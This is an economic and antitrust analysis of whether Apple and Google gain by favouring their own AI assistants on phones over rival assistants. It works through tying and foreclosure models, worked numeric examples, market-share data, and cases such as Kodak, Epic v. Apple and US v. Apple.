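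The model has two periods. In the first, a single developer charges the deployer for each use and decides how much technical information to publish. In the second, a competing developer arrives and the deployer can switch. Experience with the first developer's AI model makes it cheaper to keep adapting that model, which favors staying. The information the first developer published makes the competitor's model cheaper to adapt too, which favors switching.

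Xu and colleagues then merge the first developer with the deployer. The fee between them disappears, so the product earns more from each use and the merged company puts more work into it. In their main version, the merged company must keep using its own model. Users gain from the extra work but lose if the newcomer's model would have been better.

In one illustration by Xu and colleagues, the merger doubles the effort spent on the product in the first period, from about 3.1 units to 6.25. If experience lowers later costs only modestly (a learning strength of 0.1), effort in the second period falls from about 14.1 to 10.2, because an independent deployer would have switched. The merger raises the two companies' combined profit once learning strength exceeds about 0.12, but it makes users better off only above about 0.17. Between those values, the companies would want to merge but their users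 would be worse off.

That gap makes it risky to infer efficiency from profit. The merged company collects only part of what a better product is worth to its users, so it can choose the arrangement that is worse for them. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the remedy is to keep outside suppliers available. When the merged company can use the newcomer's model for some of its operations, it does so wherever that is more profitable, and society is better off than under a complete ban. Apple has kept some of this freedom for itself by buying in a model from Google, but iPhone owners have it only if Apple passes it on.

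### Is an assistant like a camera?

Phone makers choose the lens, the screen, the battery and hundreds of other parts, and customers don't demand a choice of lens supplier. If an AI model is one more part, the phone maker should be free to choose that too, and buyers who dislike the result can buy another phone.

The main source for the comparison of AI models to camera lenses is a critic, Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School. In Bloomberg Government's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech’s Antitrust Catch-22* (2026), she predicts that defenders of Apple's agreement with Google will make the comparison, but she names nobody who has. She argues that it holds if models are components and fails if they are general-purpose infrastructure, like search engines or app stores. She prefers the second description because models increasingly shape what information people see.

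The comparison with a camera lens works better for the model than for the assistant. Apple is responsible for Siri's quality whichever model it uses, just as it is responsible for blurred photographs, and it can replace a supplier that falls behind. The assistant is different because the user deals with it directly and may already have another one that holds her past conversations. It also chooses which delivery app or shop gets her order, while a lens has no such influence over other companies' sales. Defenders of integration can still reply that an iPhone owner can install ChatGPT beside Siri, though she cannot install another company's lens.

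### What has to be true

The case depends most on two claims about phone markets, that the platform owner can collect the value good assistants add and that people notice how good the assistants are when they buy phones. The earlier example shows what happens when these claims are less true.

Suppose buyers in the shop perceive only a quarter of the $20 difference between the two assistants. The phone company now earns $325 by admitting the rival and $320 by excluding it. Suppose also that whoever supplies the assistant later makes $15 per user from subscriptions or advertising. Exclusion then earns $335 and is more profitable than admitting the rival. If buyers noticed the whole difference, the company would earn $340 by admitting the rival, so exclusion would again be less profitable. Exclusion would also be less profitable if the company could charge the rival $15 for access.

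Apple is well placed to profit from a better assistant on the iPhone, since it sells the phone and sets its price. Google is in a weaker position on most Android phones. When a better assistant makes a Galaxy more attractive, Samsung receives the higher price, and Google benefits only through its agreements with Samsung, its other services or a charge to the assistant's supplier. In the EU, the DMA rules out that charge by requiring gatekeepers to give access for free. As with Baxter's Law, an owner that cannot charge for access has more reason to seek profit from its own assistant.

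Farrell and Weiser note that the platform's price depends on what an application is worth to the marginal buyer, who is only just willing to buy. People who rely on an assistant every day may be loyal to their phone for other reasons, while undecided buyers may care more about price and battery life. In that case, a platform owner could offer a worse choice of assistants to the people who use them most and lose few sales.

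## The case that control of the device shuts rivals out

The defence of integration depends on all four of its premises, so critics need to refute only one. Since the late 1980s, economists have built models in which a sensible company gains by shutting out a better complementary product. Several of these economists had Microsoft or Google in mind.

| Circumstance | Premise that fails | What the platform owner gains by excluding a better assistant |
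|---|---|---|
| Assistants are free and earn money from advertising or later sales | The owner can collect everything a better assistant is worth | The income from running the assistant |
| An assistant needs many users to cover its costs or to improve | People use the assistant only with the phone | A weaker rival on computers as well as phones |
| An assistant could take over the operating system's role | Exclusion today does nothing for the phone business tomorrow | A longer life for its phone business |

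### When the assistant is free

A better assistant can raise a phone's price by making the phone more useful, but advertisers' payments to the assistant's supplier do not raise it, because that money does not come from the phone's buyer.

In the earlier example, buyers value a $300 phone at $600, the company's own assistant at $30 and a rival's at $50, and each assistant costs $10 to supply. Now suppose that whoever runs the assistant earns $45 per user from advertising, and that both assistants are free because a price cannot fall below zero.

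| Per buyer | Rival admitted free | Rival excluded | Rival admitted for a $35 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the phone | $650 | $630 | $650 |
| Phone company's advertising income | $0 | $45 | $0 |
| Access fee | $0 | $0 | $35 |
| Phone company's costs | $300 | $310 | $300 |
| Phone company's profit | $350 | $365 | $385 |
| Rival's profit | $35 | $0 | $0 |
| Total value | $385 | $365 | $385 |

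Excluding the rival costs the phone company the $20 that buyers would have paid for better quality, but brings in $35 of advertising income after costs. The company ends up $15 better off, the rival loses $35, and $20 of value disappears. Buyers lose nothing in this example, because the company charges them the full value of whichever assistant comes with the phone. In a real market, people who especially liked the rival's assistant would lose too.

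Choi and Jeon proved the general result in *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Non-Negative Price Constraints* (2019, published in a journal in 2021). When people must use two products together, excluding a rival is profitable if the extra income per user is larger than the rival's lead in quality. In the example, the extra income is $35 and the quality lead is worth $20, so exclusion is profitable.

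The result depends on the price of an assistant not falling below zero. If companies could pay people to use their assistants, competition would push the payment to about $35, and buyers would pay that much more for the phone. The phone company would then earn at least $365 without excluding anyone. Choi and Jeon use a search engine to explain why such payments are impractical. If Google paid for each search, people would write programs that searched all day, and no one would look at the advertisements. A bank can offer cashback on a credit card because it earns a fee on every purchase, but an assistant is more like the search engine.

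The phone company can also get the advertising money by charging the rival for access. Any fee above $15 makes admission more profitable than exclusion, and at $35 the rival still breaks even. This helps explain payments for placement. Google paid Apple about 36% of search revenue for the default position in Safari, Siri and Spotlight, according to Scott Morton, so Apple made money from search without running a search engine. The DMA rules out access fees of this kind in the EU. Without a fee, the phone company in this example earns $350 if it admits the rival and $365 if it excludes it, so it would exclude the rival unless the law stopped it.

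Even without advertising, later sales can give a company a reason to tie its products together. Carlton and Waldman (2005), in *Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets*, studied a monopolist whose customers keep its product for two periods and may buy an improved complement in the second. Once customers own the main product, the monopolist has nothing more to charge them for, and the company that supplied the complement sells the upgrade. If upgrades are valuable enough, the monopolist ties its own complement to the main product at the start so that it can sell the upgrades itself. A company that rented out its phones could avoid the problem by raising the rent when a better assistant arrived. But renting does not always remove the motive to tie if users find it hard to leave the assistant they started with.

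Both results weaken when users can add the rival's product themselves. Carlton and Waldman find that a company gains nothing from a tie that buyers can undo. In Choi and Jeon's model, the owner earns advertising income only from people who stay with its assistant, so in the example, excluding the rival stops being profitable once about 43% of buyers add the rival's assistant. On a phone, the effect of bundling depends on the task. Bundling Gemini wins Google little of the letter writing, which a downloaded app does equally well, but more of the tasks like the driver's food order. Choi and Jeon say their original result stands when the owner ties by making the rival's product incompatible.

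The theory doesn't fit either company exactly. Apple sells phones straight to users, so the price floor of zero applies, but it has no advertising business on Google's scale. One analyst's estimate, which Choi and Jeon cite, put Google's advertising income from its apps on Android phones at about $11 billion in 2015. But Google's direct customers on Android are mostly phone makers, and it can pay Samsung without worrying that Samsung will run pointless searches. Choi and Jeon accept that the floor is the wrong assumption there and instead explain Google's contracts through network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it.

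### When a rival needs volume

Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, argued that the Chicago models could not test the main fear about tying, which is that it drives competitors out. In those models, many firms supply the tied product and each firm's unit cost is the same whatever its size. A supplier that loses half its customers can therefore carry on as before, whereas one with large fixed costs may have to close.

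Suppose a rival assistant costs $6,000 to develop and earns $40 from each of 200 users, for a profit of $2,000. Half of them use it on a phone and half only on a computer. If the phone company shuts the rival out of its phones, the rival's revenue falls to $4,000 and it closes. Each of the company's 100 phones is worth $20 less without the rival, a loss of $2,000 in all. But the company can now offer its own assistant to the 100 computer users who have lost their first choice. Exclusion is profitable if each of them is worth more than $20 to the company.

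The result depends on the computer users. Whinston proved that if people can use the second product only with the monopolist's main product, in fixed proportions, the monopolist never gains by driving the rival out. It can sell its own version of the second product cheaply and make its profit on the main product, so a rival's better version only increases sales of the main product. This proof doesn't apply to assistants because people also use them on computers.

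In Whinston's model, competition from a worse phone can also give the leading phone company a motive to exclude a rival's assistant, contrary to what defenders of integration expect. Suppose the rival's assistant adds $20 to the value of any phone. The leading company cannot raise its price by $20, because the worse phone has also become worth $20 more, so it gains nothing from the rival's success. It would gain if the rival lost enough customers to close, because the worse phone would then have no good assistant.

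Exclusion of this kind works best when the rival expects it to last, and a product's design takes longer to change than its price. Whinston mentions the accusation that IBM built extra memory into its central processors to keep out companies that sold compatible memory. Reserving access to an operating system is also a design choice. Tying becomes more attractive if the rival may have to close unless it reaches a certain profit early on, which could apply to AI companies that depend on investors.

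A later model needs neither the lasting commitment nor the rival's closure. *Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025) uses an example with two buyers, to which numbers are added here. A company sells office software that one buyer values at $130 and the other at $100. Its chat tool is worth $10 to each buyer and a rival's is worth $15, and either tool is worth $12 more to each buyer if both use it. If the products are sold separately, the company charges $100 for the software and earns $200, and both buyers choose the rival's chat tool at $5.

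Now the company sells the software and the chat tool only together, for $106. The keener buyer gets $34 of value after paying, even if the other buyer doesn't use the chat tool. Without the bundle she could get at most $27, if both buyers used a free rival tool, so she buys the bundle. The other buyer then gets $16 if he buys it too and $15 if he uses the rival's tool alone, so he also buys it. The company earns $212, and both buyers have the worse chat tool. The company could do this because its single price for the software had left the keener buyer with $30 of value after paying.

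For assistants, the network effect would have to come mainly from data, with each person's requests improving the answers others get. There is good evidence of this in internet search. Choi and colleagues cite three empirical studies, along with an American court's finding in the case against Google that user data improves search quality at every stage. Whinston gave evidence for the US government in that case.

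It is less clear how much use improves AI models, since they learn much of what they know from existing text before they have any users. Scott Morton says Google may learn from its users' requests by adjusting how a finished model answers, by training it further and by training the next one, but she doesn't estimate how much any of these helps. OpenAI already sees very large numbers of requests for writing and research, but it lacks a record of assistants working inside phone apps, such as which button completed an order and which led to a dead end. Shutting rivals out of the phone would therefore probably harm their ability to operate apps more than their ability to reason.

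Rivals can also get volume without phones, by spreading their development costs over programmers, businesses and computer users. In Choi and colleagues' model, the advantage from tying disappears if everyone can use both products at no cost.

### When an assistant could replace the operating system

A platform owner may accept a loss today to protect its phone business later. Carlton and Waldman, in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (2002), studied a rival that has a better complement than the monopolist now and could enter the monopolist's main market later. Selling both products would let the rival keep more of its complement's value, which gives it a reason to enter. If the monopolist uses tying to keep the rival out of the complement market, entering the main market may no longer be worth the cost.

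In the first phone example, which has no advertising, the phone company earned $340 per buyer with the rival admitted and $320 with it excluded, or $680 and $640 over two periods. Suppose the rival, if admitted, may become a platform in the second period and cut the phone company's profit per buyer for that period to $100. Excluding the rival is then more profitable if the chance of this is more than one in six.

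Carlton and Waldman think a successful browser could have grown into a substitute for Windows but most application programs could not, so their 2005 paper looks for other reasons why Microsoft tied those programs to Windows. In this respect, an assistant is more like the browser than a word processor. A delivery company writes one app for iOS and another for Android. If people ordered everything through one assistant, the company could connect to that assistant instead, and customers could change phones and keep ordering the same way. Scott Morton quotes a European Commission summary that describes AI services as "becoming central access points on mobile devices".

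An assistant could replace a phone's operating system only under demanding conditions. It would have to work on many kinds of phone, app developers would have to deal with it directly, and somebody would have to offer a phone system that people would accept in place of iOS or Android. The assistant also gets its access to other apps from the operating system it would replace. This makes a takeover less likely, but it also gives the operating system's owner a simple way to prevent one, by cutting off that access.

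Carlton and Waldman are cautious about turning the theory into law. In *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales* (2005), they would rule out tying cases where the main product faces competition and take "a highly conservative approach" to the rest. Under that rule, a tying case against Apple or Google would fail if the court decided that iPhones and Android phones compete. The rule fits poorly with Whinston's finding that competition from an inferior main product can create the motive to exclude rivals.

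### Making a rival worse without removing it

Apple and Google both let people download ChatGPT, so any exclusion is partial. Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* how a company can benefit without excluding a rival completely. A company that tries to drive out a competitor with very low prices loses money until the competitor leaves. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, it can profit immediately and without large cash reserves, because a rival with higher costs tends to sell less and charge more.

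On a phone, the harm to rivals can be lower quality, such as the battery drain from Home Assistant's wake word or a task that takes three more taps than it does with Gemini. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, expect harm in AI services to come through "small, persistent degradations" like these. They cite work on competing ecosystems which predicts that a platform may prefer weak rivals to none, since rivals' products still make the platform more attractive.

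*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson 2026), a companion paper, models when a company profits from giving rivals worse service. In the model, a company sells AI computing to app developers and also runs its own app. An app's quality is a weighted average of the computing service it receives and the effort its developer puts in. Worse service moves customers to the company's own app. It also discourages rival developers from investing, because their effort is spread over fewer customers. But some developers leave, and the company loses their access fees. The gap between the service the company gives itself and the service it gives rivals grows with its profit per customer, and shrinks as the access price rises and as rivals become more willing to leave.

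When the access price is zero, the company in Besanson's model always gives rivals worse service, because nothing else in the model restrains it. The DMA sets that price at zero, so regulators also have to police quality. But the company in the model sells no phones, so the model leaves out the fact that a platform owner makes its own phone less attractive when it degrades good assistants.

Critics have long thought the theory too easy to apply. A 1990 article in the Cato Institute's *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock* called such theories "no more valid than the widely discarded predatory pricing stories". Almost any improvement to a company's own product makes life harder for its competitors, so higher costs for rivals do not by themselves show harm. Besanson and Celani accept part of this criticism, since a company's own service may be faster simply because its computers sit closer together.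 They would compare users in the same region, on the same contract and under the same load, and investigate only lasting differences in speed. For example, they would investigate a difference of more than 15% in the slowest response times over a week if the company had no documented reason for it.

### Ability, incentive and effect

Competition authorities usually examine such theories in three steps. *Incentives to Foreclose*, from the antitrust publisher CPI, describes the European Commission's version for mergers between companies at different layers of an industry. The Commission asks whether the merged company could shut rivals out, wholly or partly, then whether it would have a reason to, and finally whether doing so would harm competition. The Commission's guidelines date from 2008. *Scale on Up* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Weil, reports that the Commission published a draft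 replacement in April 2026 and planned to finish it by the end of the year.

On a phone, the ability to shut out rivals is the easiest step to show, because the operating system's developer decides what each app can do. The incentive depends on whether the owner would gain more from users who switch assistants than it would lose from users who switch phones. Suppose a platform owner degrades a rival assistant that has 100 users, and 30 of them move to the owner's assistant. Each is worth $75 to the owner, so it gains $2,250. Some of the others are annoyed enough to buy a different phone, and each person who leaves costs the owner $300. Degrading the rival is therefore profitable if fewer than 7.5% of its users leave.

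| Assumptions | Gain from users who move | Cost of each user who leaves | Departures at which the owner breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 move, worth $75 each | $2,250 | $300 | 7.5 |
| Only 10 move | $750 | $300 | 2.5 |
| 30 move, worth $150 each | $4,500 | $300 | 15 |
| 30 move, and a phone user is worth only $100 | $2,250 | $100 | 22.5 |

The last row is closer to Google's position on phones that other companies make. When a Galaxy owner buys an iPhone, Samsung loses a phone sale. Google loses her app purchases and part of the income from her searches, but it can still serve her searches on the iPhone. When an iPhone owner switches to another brand, Apple loses the phone sale. If the same share of customers left, Google would therefore have more reason than Apple to degrade a rival's service.

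This calculation leaves out some costs and some gains. A phone with worse assistants is worth less to people who stay, so the owner may have to lower the phone's price. The owner would also lose any fees the rival had been paying for access. But $75 may understate what a user is worth if use improves the assistant or if a weaker rival is less likely to become a platform. These later gains are the hardest to measure, and the theories about volume and platform protection depend on them.

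Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025), in *Google's hidden empire*, blame this kind of analysis for a serious mistake. When Google bought DoubleClick, which supplied software for placing online advertisements, the European Commission decided in 2008 that Google was unlikely to bundle the two businesses, because doing so would cost it a lot in its main business and gain it little. Google later combined DoubleClick's services with its own advertising exchange, and in 2025 an American court found that it had illegally monopolised advertising technology. This does not prove that the Commission's conclusion was wrong on the facts known in 2008, but it shows how much such analysis depends on forecasts.

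Blankertz and colleagues also reproduce five conditions that economists linked to the US Federal Trade Commission thought necessary before a company could profitably extend its power from one product to another:

1. The company has substantial power over the main product.
2. It can commit itself to the bundle, for example by building the products together.
3. The second product has large economies of scale.
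4. The two products are not strong complements.
5. Suppliers of the second product cannot easily enter the market for the main one.

A phone and its assistant are strong complements, so the fourth condition would clear a platform owner almost automatically. Choi and Jeon's model shows that this can be a mistake when the assistant is free and earns money elsewhere. The 2025 model with network effects also does not need the commitment in the second condition. Authorities that used the list today would be relying on outdated economics.

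The final step is to show the effect of exclusion, which is uncertain even when exclusion is profitable. In Whinston's models, consumers often lose when a rival closes because prices rise and they have less choice, but society as a whole may gain or lose because the rival's fixed costs are also saved. In Choi and colleagues' model, tying may also bring the main product to more people. In 2026, the Commission adopted new guidelines on abuse by dominant companies. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* reports that they rely less on presumptions of harm than the 2024 draft did, but do not return to the more economic approach of 2008.

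### Whether AI services could tip to Google

Scott Morton combines several of these theories to predict that AI services could tip to Google, meaning that Google would get so far ahead that other suppliers could no longer catch up. She thinks this could happen quickly because AI is changing so fast.

She argues that most Android owners have only one phone, and that the functions Google reserves for its own assistant on that phone bring the assistant more use. The assistant may learn from that use and improve, while rivals don't get the same experience. Google can also pay for years of development more easily than newer companies can. By the time a court reached a decision, rivals might be too far behind for any remedy to help.

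She finds a precedent in search. Google had competitors there too, such as Yahoo and Bing, when it first signed exclusive contracts. It paid phone makers, browser makers, phone networks and Apple tens of billions of dollars a year to make Google the default search engine. In August 2024 a US court found that these agreements had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly because they denied rivals the searches needed to improve. On Android, Google can use the operating system's functions as well as default positions to direct users to its own AI services.

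Scott Morton would also like the Commission to investigate Apple's agreement to build its models on Gemini. Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for this. But Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year in connection with search, and she points out that Google could raise that sum and so, in effect, pay Apple to use Gemini. If the agreement kept other AI companies off the iPhone, both main routes to phone users would be closed to them. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, because the terms are mostly secret. The iPhone still links to ChatGPT, which is some evidence against complete exclusion, though she thinks the link matters little.

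The prediction will come true only if people do much of what they want from AI through a phone's built-in functions, and those functions matter more to them than differences in quality between assistants. It also requires that assistants improve greatly with use and that rivals cannot get similar experience elsewhere. Only the reserved access is well documented. Scott Morton acknowledges that several strong companies compete today and that it is unclear "how, or if" Google will carry out a foreclosure strategy.

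The comparison with search is also imperfect, because many people already open a separate app for AI. A person who types a query into the browser's search box usually sends it to one search engine and has little reason to repeat it elsewhere. The habit of opening a separate app is how ChatGPT came to lead on phones and computers that OpenAI doesn't control. Google's control will matter more if assistants come to work mainly by acting in other apps.

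Scott Morton also expects that Apple may lose customers in Europe if Android phones there offer a choice of capable assistants while iPhones go without the new Siri. That would happen only if people choose phones partly for their assistants. If enough do, a platform owner that treats rival assistants badly will lose phone sales, which could make excluding rivals unprofitable.

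## Whether competition among phone makers restrains the platform owner

Defenders of integration respond to theories of exclusion by arguing that Apple, Samsung, Google, Xiaomi and others compete for buyers, so a company would lose customers if it worsened their choice of assistants. This would happen only if dissatisfied owners had a better phone to switch to and enough of them cared about assistants to switch.

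### Many makers, two operating systems

Phone makers shipped 254.7 million phones in the third quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Omdia (Semiconductor Today, *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*).

| Maker | Phones shipped | Share | Change in a year | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 57.8 million | 23% | −5% | Android |
| Apple | 56.5 million | 22% | None | iOS |
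| Xiaomi | 30.7 million | 12% | −29% | Android |
| OPPO, with realme and OnePlus | 23.4 million | 9% | −39% | Android |
| vivo | 19.3 million | 8% | −33% | Android |
| All others | 67.0 million | 26% | Not given | Mostly Android |

No phone maker has as much as a quarter of the market, and positions change quickly. But the market is becoming more concentrated because expensive memory chips have hurt sellers of cheap phones most. Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition* puts the combined share of Samsung and Apple at 45%, about eight percentage points higher than a year earlier.

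Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the market shares. A market split equally between two companies scores 5,000 (50² + 50²), and the American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Based on Omdia's figures, phone makers score between 1,300 and 1,500, depending on how the small makers divide the last 26%. Operating systems score about 5,900, based on Android's 74% of sales, iOS's 21% and HarmonyOS's 5%. The operating-system figure overstates Google's position somewhat, since phones in mainland China run Android without Google's apps.

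The relevant number of competitors depends on whether the phone maker or the platform owner does the harm. If Xiaomi filled its phones with advertising, a customer could buy a Samsung next time and keep her Google account and nearly all her apps. If Google withholds screen automation from other companies' assistants, as it did in the first half of 2026, those assistants lack it on every Android phone, so switching to a Samsung doesn't help. Her only alternative is an iPhone, where Apple doesn't share Siri's index with other companies.

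Android makers can still put some pressure on Google. They have their own access to the low-power chip that detects wake words, so they can offer an AI company something Google does not. In February 2026 Samsung announced that its Galaxy S26 phones would respond to "Hey Plex", which starts the assistant of the AI search company Perplexity. Samsung ships about 29% of non-iPhone phones, so Google has good reason to keep it content, although Samsung can give Perplexity only what Samsung itself controls.

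Buyers can end up without a good alternative even if Google and Apple have no agreement, because each company has its own assistant to favour. Either could instead compete by selling phones on which any assistant works fully. Apple's unreleased code for replacing the model behind Siri would be a step in that direction if released. Whether opening its phones would be profitable for either company depends on how many people would switch systems to get that choice.

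### How often people change systems

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in *Mobile ecosystems* (2022), its study of Apple and Google, that few people switch between iOS and Android when they replace a phone. They expect to spend time learning a new system and moving their photos, messages and apps, and some would lose subscriptions or the use of a watch that works with only one system. The CMA saw greater obstacles to leaving the iPhone than to switching to it. It also saw little price competition between the two systems, since Apple sells mostly expensive phones and Android makers sell nearly all the cheap ones.

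In October 2025, after a further investigation, the CMA again concluded that people rarely switch, and gave both companies "strategic market status" in mobile platforms, which allows it to impose rules of conduct on them. British law required the CMA to look at least five years ahead, so the decision implies that it did not expect AI or new kinds of device to remove the companies' power before about 2030.

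American evidence is similar. According to the US government's complaint against Apple, filed in March 2024, nearly 90% of American iPhone owners who replace their phone buy another iPhone. If people replace their phones every four years, a 10% loss at each replacement means that about 2.5% of owners leave each year for any reason. By the previous section's break-even calculation, degrading a rival assistant stays profitable until 7.5% of its users leave for that reason alone.

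A low rate of switching does not prove that people are trapped. Apple attributes it to customers liking their phones, and contented owners look the same as trapped ones in these figures. The present rate also doesn't show how many would leave if the phone got worse, which is the figure that matters. Counterpoint Research (2026) does describe a "steady trickle" of Android users switching to Apple in Western Europe in the first quarter of 2026. Switching may also be getting easier, since Apple and Google have worked on a way to transfer data directly from one system to the other, and Apple added its part in iOS 26.3.

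A person's choice of assistant can make it easier or harder to switch phones. ChatGPT runs on both iPhones and Android phones, so a person who keeps her plans and past conversations there can switch and still have them. Siri runs only on Apple's devices. If Apple wins a user from ChatGPT to Siri, she may therefore become less likely to buy another company's phone. Apple would then lose fewer phone sales by behaving badly, which weakens the threat that is supposed to deter it. This effect is weaker for Google, because Gemini also runs on the iPhone.

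### Whether anyone buys a phone for its assistant

Omdia said in October 2026 that AI "is not yet a major purchase driver for consumers", as Semiconductor Today reported. In a survey that the technology site CNET published in 2025, 11% of American adults said they would upgrade their phone for AI features, and far more named price or battery life. The European Commission seems to disagree, since it refers to "clear consumer demand for AI-powered devices" in its summary of the Android case, which Scott Morton quotes. People may well enjoy AI features once they have them but still choose a phone for its camera.

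Apple's sales are stronger evidence than the surveys. Apple promised a more capable Siri in June 2024, postponed it the following March and did not release it until September 2026, while Android phones had Gemini. Apple (2026) still reported record iPhone revenue for a September quarter, and its finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said the year was the iPhone's best in every one of Apple's geographic segments, according to a report quoted in *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026). The quarter ended on 26 September, twelve days after Siri AI came out, so the new assistant can explain very little of these results.

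Two things limit what Apple's results prove. First, the old Siri mostly set timers and answered simple questions, as did its competitors for much of that time, so buyers had little reason to prefer one over another. An assistant that reliably orders dinner and rebooks a flight may matter more to them. Second, iPhone owners could download ChatGPT throughout, so they did not have to leave Apple to get a good assistant. Apple may have sold as many phones as it did partly because it allowed ChatGPT on the iPhone, as the defenders' theory predicts.

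Makers may compete more over assistants as AI moves onto the phone. Scott Morton points out that some makers sell powerful hardware that can run a model locally, while others sell cheaper phones that rely on data centres. Someone with a cheap phone would get poor results from an assistant designed for local processing, so she expects buyers to learn which assistants suit which phones. She sees this variety as a source of innovation, provided Android is open enough for AI companies to work closely with each maker.

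### Buyers who look ahead and owners who cannot leave

Economists have studied a similar problem in *aftermarkets*, the markets for things people need only once they own a machine, such as printer ink or repairs. A buyer who thinks ahead adds up the price of the machine and what it will cost her later. If one maker charges $30 more for ink over the life of a printer, she will pay that maker $30 less for the printer, so it gains nothing. Competition in printers then protects her, even though each maker completely controls its own ink.

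Many buyers do not know what costs will follow the purchase, or never add them up. Others bought the device before the maker raised its charges, and they will put up with any increase smaller than the cost of replacing it.

The same reasoning applies to a phone company that makes rival assistants worse. Suppose it has 100 customers who replace their phones every four years, so it sells 25 phones a year. The change makes each phone worth $20 less to its buyer over the phone's life. Switching to another system would cost more than $20, so nobody leaves. Thirty owners switch to the company's own assistant, and each brings in $15 a year, for a total of $450 a year.

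| How much of the $20 buyers notice | Cut in the phone's price | Lost phone income per year | Yearly result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $20 | $500 | −$50 |
| Nine-tenths | $18 | $450 | $0 |
| Half | $10 | $250 | +$200 |
| None | $0 | $0 | +$450 |

In this example, competition for new buyers protects existing owners only if those buyers notice more than nine-tenths of the harm. The result also depends on how many phones the company sells. If its customers kept their phones for five years, it would sell 20 a year, and the conduct would be profitable even if every buyer foresaw it. Shipments of phones other than iPhones were about a quarter lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so Google currently has fewer new Android sales relative to the number of people who already own an Android phone. Apple's shipments held steady, so it has not seen the same shift.

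Carl Shapiro argued in *Aftermarkets and Consumer Welfare* (1995) that harm of this kind is usually small where makers compete hard for new customers, because a company that exploits existing customers damages its reputation and later sales. However, Borenstein, MacKie-Mason and Netz argued in *Antitrust Policy in Aftermarkets* (1995) that even strong competition leaves some harm, because every seller weighs new sales against the profit from customers who are already locked in. Phone owners do buy again every few years, which supports Shapiro's argument. But a phone is harder to judge before buying than a printer, because the platform owner can change what assistants are allowed to do through a software update after the sale.

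### From Kodak's photocopiers to the App Store

The US Supreme Court considered the theory in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992). Kodak sold and repaired photocopiers, and in the mid-1980s it stopped supplying parts to independent companies that competed with it for repairs. Kodak argued that it could not have power over repairs because copier buyers could choose other brands.

The Court ruled six to three that this did not follow automatically. Customers might find it hard to work out what a copier would cost over its life, and those who already owned one might find it expensive to replace. The independent companies could therefore take their case to trial, where a jury later found against Kodak. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that any maker of a distinctive machine has this sort of power over the machine's owners, and that competition for new sales limits it.

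The Court was concerned that Kodak might offer good terms to large, well-informed customers and worse ones to everybody else. That concern applies less to phones, because Apple and Google supply much the same operating system to everyone in a country. If enough buyers are careful, they protect the careless ones too.

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, tried to use the theory against Apple. Epic objected that iPhone apps had to come from Apple's App Store and use Apple's payment system. It argued that iPhone owners were locked in, so iPhone app distribution was a market of its own in which Apple had no competitors. In September 2021, after a trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that market definition. She defined the market as mobile game transactions, including those on Android. Apple's share of that market was between 52% and 57%, and she decided that Epic had not proved a monopoly.

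In April 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, upheld her conclusion. It listed what a plaintiff has to prove before a court will treat one brand as a separate aftermarket:

1. Buyers do not generally know about the restriction when they choose the phone.
2. Significant information costs stop them from working out what the phone will cost over its life.
3. They would face significant costs, in money or otherwise, if they changed brands.
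4. The ordinary evidence about which products people treat as substitutes does not contradict the proposed market.

Epic had no evidence that iPhone buyers were generally unaware of Apple's rules. Gonzalez Rogers had found that people might stay with the iPhone because they were satisfied with it, so low switching did not establish lock-in. The appeals court also saw some benefit in Apple's closed approach, because buyers could choose between it and the more open Android.

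An AI company that sued over assistants might do better than Epic at showing that buyers did not know about the restrictions. Most iPhone owners know that their apps come from Apple's store, but few could say which assistants may read the screen or press buttons in another app. Some of these functions were added after people bought their phones. The appeals court's point about a choice between open and closed systems would also be weaker if both platform owners reserved such functions for their own assistants. The plaintiff would still need better evidence on switching costs than Epic had.

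### United States v. Apple

The US government avoided Epic's difficulty by suing over phones. In March 2024, the Department of Justice and 16 state and district attorneys general accused Apple of monopolising the American smartphone market and a narrower market for "performance smartphones", which excludes entry-level models. According to *Judge Allows Justice Department's iPhone Monopolization Suit to Proceed*, a summary by the law firm Mintz, the complaint puts Apple's share at 65% of the wider market and 70% of the narrower one. These figures are higher than Apple's share of phones sold because they measure revenue.

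| Market | Apple's share | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped worldwide, third quarter of 2026 | 22% | Omdia |
| Phones sold in the United States, third quarter of 2026 | 54% | Counterpoint Research |
| Mobile game transactions | 52–57% | Judge Gonzalez Rogers |
| Smartphone revenue in the United States | 65% | US government |
| Performance smartphone revenue in the United States | 70% | US government |
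| App distribution on the iPhone | 100% | Epic, rejected by the court |

Apple asked the court in New Jersey to dismiss the case. It argued that the market was global, which would cut its share to well under half, and that antitrust law could not make it open its platform on other companies' preferred terms. Judge Julien Neals refused on 30 June 2025. He reasoned that the government could plausibly treat the United States as a market because American buyers want the services of American retailers and use promotions available only in the country.

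Apple also relied on the rule that American companies may generally choose whom to deal with. Neals held that the rule did not apply because the government accused Apple of restricting developers and phone users, not of refusing to deal with rival phone makers. He said Apple's claim that its design choices protect security and privacy raised questions of fact that the parties would have to resolve through evidence.

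At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the ruling established no facts about Apple's power. Mintz's lawyers expected the case to last for years.

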